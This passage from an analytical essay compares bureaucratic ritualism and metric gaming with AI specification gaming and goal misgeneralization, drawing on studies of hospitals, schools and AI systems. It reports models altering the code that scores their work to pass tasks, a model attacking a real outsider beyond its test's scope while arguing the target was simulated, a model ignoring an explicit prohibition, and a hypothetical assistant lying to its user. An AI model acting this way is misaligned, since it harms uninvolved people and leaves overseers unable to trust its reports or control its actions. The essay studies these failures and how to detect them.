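The researchers also varied the number of constraints, asking eight models to include between one and 16 particular keywords in their answers to mathematics problems. The models met over 94% of these constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Adding the first five keywords lowered accuracy, as Lalitha would expect, but adding more lowered it only a little further.

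Part of the loss came from the longer questions rather than the constraints. When Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding constraints, six models kept between 92.6% and 97.9% of their successes. With constraints, they kept between 86.5% and 91.3%. For each model, the constraints lowered that share by about three to eight percentage points beyond the effect of a longer question.

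Lalitha suggests that constraints draw a model's attention away from the goal. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues found that models gave more weight to the words of the constraints in failed answers to mathematics problems than in successful ones, especially towards the end. This is a correlation, however, and a model might return to the constraints because its solution is already going badly.

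Most of the failures are not the kind Lalitha defined. Qi and colleagues inspected 50 of them and found two main types. In one, the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer, which the fifth condition appears to exclude. In the other, it found the right solution but left out something the task required, such as the units. An official who did that would be careless about procedure rather than devoted to it.

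Other researchers have asked whether a required format lowers accuracy. According to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Tam and colleagues reported that it does, but Kurt attributed their result to the design of the prompts and the software that extracted the answers. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that their own software kept missing correct mathematical answers inside unfamiliar markup, so they had a language model score the answers instead. This reduced the measured loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it.

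Lee and colleagues tested ten models with four formats, including JSON, a standard way of arranging data in labelled fields. When the prompt only requested a format, all six models with publicly available weights lost accuracy, with average losses between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points. Three newer models from commercial laboratories gained slightly on average. They conclude that the loss is not inherent to structured output. If so, at most some models fail more with every added constraint.

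In the third experiment, smaller requests caused larger losses. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added trivial bans, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", to 40 questions that called for a full explanation. A judging model rated the answers from seven models 17% to 48% less comprehensive under these bans. For three of the models, a closer analysis found that the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Ten human evaluators also found the restricted answers less helpful.

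The models were able to do better. When three of them answered freely and then rewrote the answer without the banned item, the rewritten answers kept 59% to 96% of the original length. The cause seems to lie in the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. In the same test, bans had small and inconsistent effects on base models, and one improved slightly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues infer that assistants learn a narrow set of templates for good answers and fall back on a minimal reply when a ban blocks those templates. This resembles Merton's trained incapacity.

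Their results for pairs of bans are awkward for Lalitha's hypothesis:

| Change in comprehensiveness | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | −27.0% | −60.9% | −19.0% |
| No commas or colons | −29.8% | −60.5% | −31.2% |
| No commas or bullet points | −24.1% | −38.8% | −3.2% |

Adding a ban on colons made a clear difference only to Mistral. Adding a ban on bullet points made all three models' answers more comprehensive than they had been with the ban on commas alone. The choice of constraint evidently matters more than the number of constraints.

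A ban on commas also does nothing to help a reader understand an explanation, whereas a log's headings are supposed to help its reader. The three experiments show that added constraints often make answers worse, but none tested whether a reader could use the output for a stated purpose. None gave the same tasks to people either, so the contrast with people remains untested.

### The key without a door

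A language model can also be drawn to a means that no instruction requires. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through small mazes laid out as text. They prompted it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time.

In the first maze, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it did so every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The third maze had two equally short paths to the goal, with the key on one of them. The researchers compared this maze with an identical one that had no key.

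| Maze | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two paths, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Two paths, no key | n/a | 75.5% |

In the maze with a key and no door, about 97% of the model's moves were optimal. Of the others, 75% went towards the key, although a random wrong move would often do that too. In the maze with two paths, taking the key required no extra steps, so choosing that path was a preference and not a mistake. The success rate there was lower by about four runs in a hundred.

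Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually bring progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always override this association. The prompt could also explain the behavior, because it described how keys and doors work even when the maze had no door, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open one. A model that gave this instruction too much weight would fetch the key to follow a procedure that served no purpose in that maze.

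Specification gaming does not fit, because the key earned nothing and the detour went against the request for the fewest steps. Lalitha's term does not fit either, because no constraint required the model to take a useless key and it nearly always achieved the stated goal. Ritualism is also a poor fit, because the model skipped the useless key in 83% of the runs, and Merton's official would not have skipped it. The detours do resemble ritualism, since the model carried out a step that no longer had a point.

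If the researchers' conjecture is right, the best sociological term for the case is trained incapacity, and the machine-learning term is a weak form of goal misgeneralization. The case resembles the Keys and Chests agent that collected surplus keys, but Langosco and colleagues knew exactly what they had rewarded. Arghal and colleagues did not train GPT-OSS-20B, so they could not check whether the feedback it received about keys in training had been correct.

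The model's map of the maze may also have been wrong. In mazes without keys, the researchers trained a separate program to reconstruct this map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. The reconstructions were only about 70% accurate, but they suggest that some moves that look like attraction to the wrong thing are errors about where things are. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that machine learning needs another term.

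### Organizations that no single member represents

Like most comparisons between the two literatures, Lalitha's pairs one model with one bureaucrat. Many organizational sociologists would start with the organization instead. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they make the work more efficient. A company might employ economists whose analyses nobody reads, because the analyses reassure investors. An organization that conforms in this way gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive.

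But the approved structure may interfere with the work. According to Meyer and Rowan, organizations deal with this by "decoupling" the structure from their staff's daily work. These organizations inspect and coordinate less, and rely on a "logic of confidence and good faith". At the benefits office, managers might adopt a hardship policy to satisfy the ministry while the clerks keep refusing everyone without a utility bill.

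This is almost the reverse of ritualism, since the ritualist does exactly what the policy requires. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) described a second kind of decoupling that is closer to ritualism, a gap between means and ends. They argued that this gap has become more common and has greater consequences, and that the usual idea of decoupling, as a gap between policy and practice, obscures it. The organization carries out its policy, but the policy does little for the goal. The clerks might hold a hardship interview with every applicant and file a full report, without anybody knowing whether the interviews help money reach the right people.

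Bromley and Powell expect such organizations to grow more complex, divert resources from their core goals and remain in perpetual reform. This constant reform distinguishes them from Merton's ritualists. Merton wrote in his 1938 paper that in groups where people have forgotten the original purposes, stability is largely assured and "change is flouted". An office that redesigns its hardship interview every year has lost track of its purpose but is not attached to any particular procedure.

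An organization might be ritualistic when none of its members is. Suppose the clerk thinks it absurd to refuse the woman whose house burned down, but expects the appeals desk to reverse the decision. The appeals officer has authority only to check whether the clerk applied the rule. The auditor counts the files that contain a utility bill, and assumes that another department checks whether claimants get their money. All three want the woman to be paid, and none values the bill for its own sake, but the office will refuse her and everyone like her for as long as the arrangement lasts.

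Whether this is ritualism depends on which part of Merton's account we treat as essential. The office still follows its procedure after the purpose has been forgotten, which is how Merton's 1938 paper describes ritualistic groups. But in 1940 he explained goal displacement as a transfer of feeling from aims to rules, and nobody in this office has made that transfer. An organization can therefore behave ritualistically without the psychological process that Merton thought produced ritualism.

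Some evidence suggests that organizations can fail in this way without anybody intending it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the separation was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. That finding concerns policies that firms did not practise, so it supports the possibility of ritualism without ritualists only by analogy.

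Software built around a language model can have the same structure as the benefits office. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models that must answer in a rigid format, calls the worrying case "wrong answer, valid schema". A program that checks only the schema will accept such an answer, and a manager who sees only the acceptance rate will conclude that the system works. The model may have been trying to solve the problem, and the checking program worked as its developers intended. In that case the failure arises from how the parts fit together, and neither goal misgeneralization nor Lalitha's term covers it. The first describes a single trained system, and the second applies only to a model that treats the format as sufficient.

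## Whether the agent knows it is missing the purpose

Most people would assume that the clerk who closed nine files unread knew the weekly report was misleading, and that the clerk who turned away the woman without a utility bill saw nothing wrong. In ordinary usage, a metric gamer, unlike a ritualist, knows that the measure is being cheated. If the two pairs match one to one, we would expect AI systems that game a specification to know that they are defeating the designer's intent, and those that have misgeneralized a goal not to know. The cross-cutting view predicts no such pattern, because the point at which an error entered training does not determine what the agent later knows.

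A system can meet either machine-learning definition whether or not it knows what its designers wanted. Specification gaming requires a high score without the outcome the designers intended, so the circling boat qualifies even though nothing suggests that it had any concept of a race. Goal misgeneralization requires competent behaviour that fits the wrong goal.

### What ritualists realize

Merton's account of officials comes close to ordinary usage. He wrote that "full realization of the inadequacy is seldom attained" among officials still attached to what the rules mean to them. The words "full" and "seldom" allow for officials who partly realize it and a few who realize it completely. He did not estimate the number of either.

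His officials do not lack information. He described clients who are convinced their own case is special and who object when an official treats it as one of a category. At the Greenwich Employment Exchange, some unemployed men complained of the clerks' superior attitude. An official who deals with the public therefore hears fairly often that a rule is working badly. The benefits clerk had seen the fire brigade's report and could presumably have explained that the office asks for a utility bill to stop people claiming twice. The clerk had the facts to see that refusing the woman was pointless, but may never have put them together.

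Some officials know they are missing the purpose. The French public employees who slowed their work by following every rule to the letter knew what they were doing. Crozier's clerk, who follows instructions to avoid blame, may also see that the result is absurd. None of these people is sincerely attached to the rules, but a clerk who is might also know that the rule has failed this applicant and still believe that clerks should never make exceptions.

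### Gaming in the English health service

In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined how hospitals and ambulance services in England responded to government targets. From 2001, the Department of Health published a star rating for each organization, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", managers whose organizations did badly risked public embarrassment and dismissal.

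Reported performance improved sharply. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the figures were 10%, 16% and 22%. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the English improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

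They define gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance fall where no target applies. They describe three forms, all of which were common under Soviet production targets:

- Ratchet effects occur when managers hold back because this year's result will set next year's target. A wise Soviet director, according to one economist, would fulfil the plan by 105% but never by 125%.
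- Threshold effects occur when performance crowds towards the target, since those who are already beating it have no reason to stay ahead.
- Output distortions occur when an organization meets its target at the expense of something important that the target leaves out.

In the worst example of output distortion, a hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, so some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Others cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance.

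From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only 40%. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. But at some services, the number of recorded responses jumped at eight minutes, when it should have declined unevenly from one minute to the next. This strongly implied that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected health services, found evidence of such "corrections" at a third of ambulance services.

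A spike like that is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show who knew about it. The rules were ambiguous about when the clock started, and services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of calls as life-threatening. A controller who had learned to start the clock late could have contributed to the spike in good faith.

The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments looked like deliberate manipulation, while others were made by junior staff following an established procedure that happened to be wrong. These staff worked like ritualists but produced the kind of false record a gamer would. Somebody may have designed the procedure to make the hospital look good, but the staff who followed it need not have known that.

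In a later spot check of 41 trusts, the Audit Commission found reporting errors at 19 and evidence that three had deliberately misreported waiting lists. From these and other studies, Bevan and Hood estimated that between 7% and 33% of organizations had engaged in gaming.

They also distinguish four types of people and organizations by their motives:

| Type | Shares the government's goals? | Conduct | Example |
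|---|---|---|---|
| Saints | Not always | Voluntarily disclose their own shortcomings | St George's, a hospital trust that suspended its own transplant work after two runs of bad results |
| Honest triers | Broadly | Do not volunteer their failures, but do not manipulate data | Bristol Royal Infirmary, which did not hide very high death rates in children's heart surgery |
| Reactive gamers | Broadly | Game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity | Health trusts that refused bookings more than 48 hours ahead because of a target to see patients within 48 hours |
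| Rational maniacs | No | Manipulate data to conceal what they are doing | Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients |

Reactive gamers broadly share the government's goals, so people can game a target and still care about its purpose. A manager may want patients treated promptly but still adjust the figures to keep their job. The honest triers show that an organization can also fail its patients terribly without gaming anything. Bevan and Hood expected some saints and honest triers to become gamers over time, as they learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage.

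The government itself may have preferred not to know about the gaming. Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious observer could interpret the lack of auditing as a "Nelson's eye" game, named after the British admiral who held a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. Ministers who do not look for gaming can truthfully say they are unaware of it, although they are partly responsible for their ignorance.

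### Models that cheat on tasks

In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that leading models had cheated on programming and research tasks by altering the code that scored their work, or by finding a stored answer and copying it. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the research tasks let the model see how its work would be scored.

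METR also asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its approach matched the user's intentions, and it answered no all ten times. METR concluded that the models could understand what users wanted and that their cheating did not result from confusion about the task. o3's behavior is closer than the boat's to what people ordinarily mean by gaming a metric.

However, an agent that recognizes a cheat when asked about it may not have recognized it at the time. The clerk who refused the woman might also admit, if a friend asked that evening, that the office had treated her badly. o3's answer to METR's question shows that it could judge its own behaviour correctly, but not that it had made that judgement before it cheated.

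METR added that the models received no reward for their scores in its tests. It took the cheating as evidence that the models had learned to cheat for reward in training and continued to do so on similar tasks. In the terms used earlier, METR observed task gaming and inferred misspecified-reward exploitation. The file-closing clerk had a weekly target to meet. If METR was right about the cause, o3 cheated out of habit after the reward had gone, even though it could state that the user would object.

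### An attack that continued when the target was real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, went further by comparing a model's judgements with its actions in the same situation. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but had deliberately left the model with internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

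During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had misread the situation, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access.

When a task produces more text than a model can process at once, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue its task in some runs, and in others asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the test permitted the attack.

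After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the additions did not reduce how often it attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The instruction was therefore far more effective than the facts that would have justified it. Mythos 5 resembled Merton's official in giving more weight to a rule than to the reason for it. Unlike the official, who follows rules too rigidly, Mythos 5 sometimes ignored even an explicit prohibition.

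Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. A model can apparently answer one question about a situation correctly and another incorrectly, so it is hard to say in general whether it "knows" that it is doing harm.

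Many of the attacks involved no visible thought about harm. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Those runs often also included a statement that the people or systems were simulated.

The reasons models gave for this belief were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability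 does not explain them.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about separate incidents in its own tests. It found "biased reasoning", in which Claude models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A model that reasons this way is only partly aware. It has the evidence and can often judge it correctly when asked, but while working it tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. The ministers who did not audit their hospitals were in a similar position.

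Knowledge had more influence on some other models. The researchers also created 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to complete a hacking task. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But Anthropic's newer models were also more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, which may partly explain their restraint.

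The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge they have no clear way to verify. Another weakness is that the replay really was a simulation, so a model that dismissed the added information as false would have been right. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

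The incident does not fit clearly into either machine-learning category. The researchers suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to judge harm correctly when asked directly, but not to act on that judgement during long, difficult tasks. That would be a failure of generalization. They also suspect that training favoured finishing the task, which might point to a flaw in the reward. They lacked the information about training needed to decide. Among Merton's categories, the model best fits the innovator, who still wants the goal but has dropped the approved means.

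### An agent that could see its reward falling

An experiment on a much simpler system shows the difference between having information and using it. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. The agent did not know the order at the start. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, the world sometimes contained a second player, controlled by a fixed program, that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow this guide and to remember the route when the guide disappeared.

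The researchers then replaced the guide with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and lost more and more reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. The reward in training had been correct, so this was goal misgeneralization. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability.

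The agent received its past reward as part of its input. Shah and colleagues say it could in principle have worked out from this that it was visiting the wrong spheres. They would have liked it to follow the guide until the first penalty and then explore on its own. But the guide had always been right in training, so the agent probably had little practice in treating a penalty as a reason to stop following it.

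The falling reward was available to the agent, much as clients' complaints are available to Merton's official. Both kept receiving information that something was wrong, and neither changed what they did. There is little basis for saying that the game-playing agent knew it was failing, since nobody could ask it. The researchers could ask Mythos 5, and its answers show that even a correct judgement may have no effect on behaviour.

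### Knowing and unknowing cases of each failure

Each of the four failures has cases on both sides of the line that ordinary usage draws:

| Failure | Agent probably does not know | Agent probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ritualism | An official who has fully absorbed the rules | An official who sees that the rule has failed but thinks exceptions are wrong |
| Metric gaming | Junior hospital staff who follow an incorrect waiting-list procedure | Managers who deliberately misstate waiting lists |
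| Goal misgeneralization | The agent that follows the bad guide | A hypothetical assistant that books restaurants against its user's wishes |
| Specification gaming | The circling boat | A model that cheats on a test and can state that the user would object |

The assistant in the third row learned to arrange a woman's social life before the pandemic. In one version of the example, she asks for a video call because she does not want to get sick, and the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID-19. It knows what she wants and lies to pursue something else. Shah and colleagues still class this as goal misgeneralization, because the assistant learned the wrong goal from correct feedback.

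Some agents in each failure therefore know they are missing the purpose and others do not, so this knowledge cannot distinguish ritualism from metric gaming or goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. Gamers may still be more likely than ritualists to know, as ordinary usage implies, because falsifying a record usually requires some idea of what the true record would be, whereas people can apply a rule without understanding its purpose. This is a reasonable guess about people, but none of the studies counted how many ritualists and gamers know what they are doing.

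The guess is less safe for AI systems. Shah and colleagues expect that in the worst cases of goal misgeneralization, a model actively tricks people into believing it is doing what they want. A model would have no reason to do that unless it knew they wanted something else. If Shah and colleagues are right, the most dangerous counterpart of the ritualist would be a system that understands its designers' purpose very well.

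## How each view would detect the failure

An inspector who cannot tell what a clerk knows can still check which claims the clerk gets wrong. If the one-to-one match is right, the method that detects goal misgeneralization should also detect ritualism, and the method that detects specification gaming should also detect metric gaming.

A clerk who has learned a rule that suits nearly every applicant gets ordinary claims right, so an inspector who checks only those will miss the failure. The inspector has to find or build a case in which following the rule doesn't serve its purpose. In CoinRun, for example, the agent's error appeared only when the researchers moved the coin.

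Gaming should show up in ordinary cases as soon as somebody uses a second measure to check whether the work serves its purpose. The nine files that the other clerk closed unread were ordinary ones. An inspector who reread ten of that week's forty files, chosen at random, would have only about a 5% chance of missing all nine.

### The limits of random audits

Suppose a share *x* of claims is exceptional, and an inspector audits *n* claims chosen at random from a large number. The probability that none of them is exceptional is:

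(1 − *x*)ⁿ

| Share of claims that is exceptional | Chance that 30 audits miss them all | Audits needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

Thirty audits would probably be enough if ten claims in 100 were exceptional, as in the earlier example. If only one in 100 is exceptional, 30 audits will miss all the exceptional claims about three times in four, and the clerk's record will look perfect.

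The inspector must also recognize when the clerk has mishandled an exceptional claim. If 10% of claims are exceptional and the inspector recognizes only half of these mistakes, the chance that 30 audits reveal nothing rises from 4% to 21%. An inspector who checks only whether the clerk followed the rule will never find this kind of mistake, however many claims they audit.

A directed search works much better than a larger sample, because everyone the utility-bill rule wrongly turns away is among the refusals. If half of all refusals are wrong, a random sample of five has only about a 3% chance of including none of the mistakes. But the inspector has to suspect that the rule turns people away wrongly. Auditing refusals would not catch someone who claimed twice with genuine bills from two addresses, because the clerk would have approved both claims.

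The inspector could also test the clerk without waiting for a fire, by sending in an applicant who has a fire brigade's report but no bill. A clerk who suspects a test may behave unusually well, though, and AI developers have the same difficulty with models that recognize simulations.

### Goals that training leaves undetermined

The formula does not help when the share of exceptional cases is zero. In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so watching more of those levels could not have shown whether the agent was pursuing the coin.

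Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this point. Their main subject is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of their results applies to any goal. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation available for training. For a training objective U and another goal Ũ, the condition is:

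best policies for U under σ = best policies for Ũ under σ, for every σ in S

Here a policy is a way of choosing actions, σ is a distribution of situations, and S is the set of distributions available for training. Suppose that U and Ũ call for very different behaviour outside S, and that training might produce any agent that does as well as possible on U within S. Training might then produce an agent that pursues Ũ in new situations, because nothing in training rules out such an agent.

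In one of the paper's examples, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system might learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. The two predictions match in training but differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers most need the system's help.

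The proof shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes a training method that does not favour any agent over another that performs equally well. Real training methods favour some goals, such as going right in CoinRun, over others. An inspector who understood those tendencies would know better which cases to build.

### Predicting a goal from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions. They trained agents to reach objects in small mazes. The 12 objects combined three colours with four shapes. Some agents learned to pursue a single object, such as a red cross, while others learned to pursue one object and then a second. An agent that reliably reaches red crosses might be pursuing red things, crosses or only red crosses.

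The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 runs each, and included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen as a goal. Nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, but they mostly did. When the researchers gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

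Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second stage, even when it did not reward them. When both training goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It represents what the agent values with ten numbers, although the agent's own network has 4.8 million adjustable parameters. In the simplest case, with one stage of training and no initial preferences, the model says:

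value of another object = value of the training goal × similarity to the training goal

The similarity depends on how strongly each feature affects learning. For example, suppose that shape counts four times as much as colour and that the agent does not confuse one feature with another. After training on a red cross, the agent would give a black cross four-fifths of the red cross's value and a red ring one-fifth. If the red cross has a value of 5, the other two have values of 4 and 1. The model converts the difference into a probability:

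P(black cross rather than red ring) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽⁴⁻¹⁾) ≈ 95%

The full model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried, even when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

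A method like this could help an inspector decide which conflicts to test first. A benefits office might look at its clerks' previous jobs, since someone who spent years detecting fraud may be especially unwilling to waive proof of address.

The evidence comes from one kind of network in simple mazes, and the researchers trained each agent only once. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, and it usually went to a yellow gem rather than a red line, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape in that experiment. An inspector therefore cannot assume that the same feature will matter most in another experiment.

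### Retesting pupils in Chicago

Research on school tests supports the prediction that gaming shows up in ordinary cases. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had the answers that pupils in grades three to seven gave to each question of a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs in each classroom:

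- Scores rose unusually fast one year, then rose very little or fell the next.
- The answers formed unlikely patterns, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils, or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who had missed easy ones.

Either sign can occur by chance in an honest classroom, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how often both would occur together without cheating. In the simple version of their method, the two signs are unrelated in honest classrooms, and the minimum number of cheating classrooms is:

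B − (N × S × A)

N is the total number of classrooms. S is the share of honest classrooms with suspicious score changes, A is the share of honest classrooms with suspicious answers, and B is the number of all classrooms with both signs. If N is 1,000 and S and A are both 10%, chance alone would produce about ten classrooms with both signs. If B is 50, at least 40 classrooms probably cheated, though the calculation does not identify which ones.

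Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4–5% of the total, when they allowed the two signs to be related. In one suspicious classroom, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. Pupils in that class gained an average of 1.7 years of progress that year, compared with 0.9 in similar classes, and their scores fell the following year.

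These patterns, like the spike in ambulance times at eight minutes, were visible in the gamed figures, but confirming the suspicion of cheating required testing the pupils again. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a retest in spring 2002, for which the school district let the two economists help choose classrooms. Specially trained staff gave the pupils another version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely.

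They retested 117 classrooms, including 76 that they suspected of cheating. The others were classrooms chosen at random and classrooms that probably had good teachers, because their gains were large but their answers weren't suspicious. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a school year.

| Classrooms | Average change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | −16.2 |
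| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations of cheating | −6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | Slight increase |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | −2.3 |

The classrooms with good teachers are the most useful comparison, because their scores should also have fallen if pupils had made less effort on a retest that did not count, or if high scores tended to fall on any second attempt. The contrast was weaker in mathematics, where scores fell by more than ten points in the two groups with suspicious answers but also by 3.3 points in the classrooms with good teachers.

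Random retests would also have worked here. If 4–5% of classrooms cheat, a random sample of 100 will miss them all only about 1% of the time. Chicago had retested about 100 classrooms a year, and until a few years earlier it had chosen them at random. Yet Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test, so sample size was probably not the obstacle.

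Their method looked for altered answers and similar cheating, so it was unlikely to detect a teacher who gave pupils extra time or spent the year teaching to the test. A retest would also have had trouble detecting teaching to the test, because pupils prepared for one version would have been prepared for another.

### Comparing a high-stakes test with another test

The experiment in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) shows how much the choice of second measure matters. The researchers studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. The district published each school's results, and schools felt considerable pressure to do well. It used one commercial test, called Test C in the study, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

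The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for pupils in the seventh month of third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored as follows:

| Test and year | Median school's score |
|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, 1990 | 3.83 |

Scores fell when the new test arrived and then recovered within three years. The schools had made good progress if judged by Test B alone, but they scored about four months lower on the old test than in 1986. Adjusting the 1990 Test C score to more recent national norms lowered it to 3.7, six months below the Test B score.

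The gap between the two tests is probably not due to pupils making little effort on the one that did not count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group of pupils a parallel version of Test B that did not count either. Those pupils scored within one month of their official results.

This check also shows that Chicago's method would have found nothing wrong in this district, because retesting pupils with another version of the same test exposes altered answer sheets but not a year of lessons fitted to that test. A second measure therefore has to differ from the first in whatever feature people have exploited. Education Week (2008) identifies predictability as the underlying condition, since teachers can prepare pupils in a way that inflates scores only if they know something about the coming test.

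The reading results were less consistent. Pupils again scored about four months lower on Test C than in 1986, but the median pupil who took both tests in 1990 had the same grade equivalent on each.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* criticizes the experiment because the researchers identified neither the district nor the tests, which makes the result hard for others to check. It also objects to researchers who attribute inflated scores to test preparation and rule out deliberate cheating. The comparison by Koretz and colleagues cannot distinguish between them, because test preparation and cheating would both raise scores on Test B without raising them on Test C.

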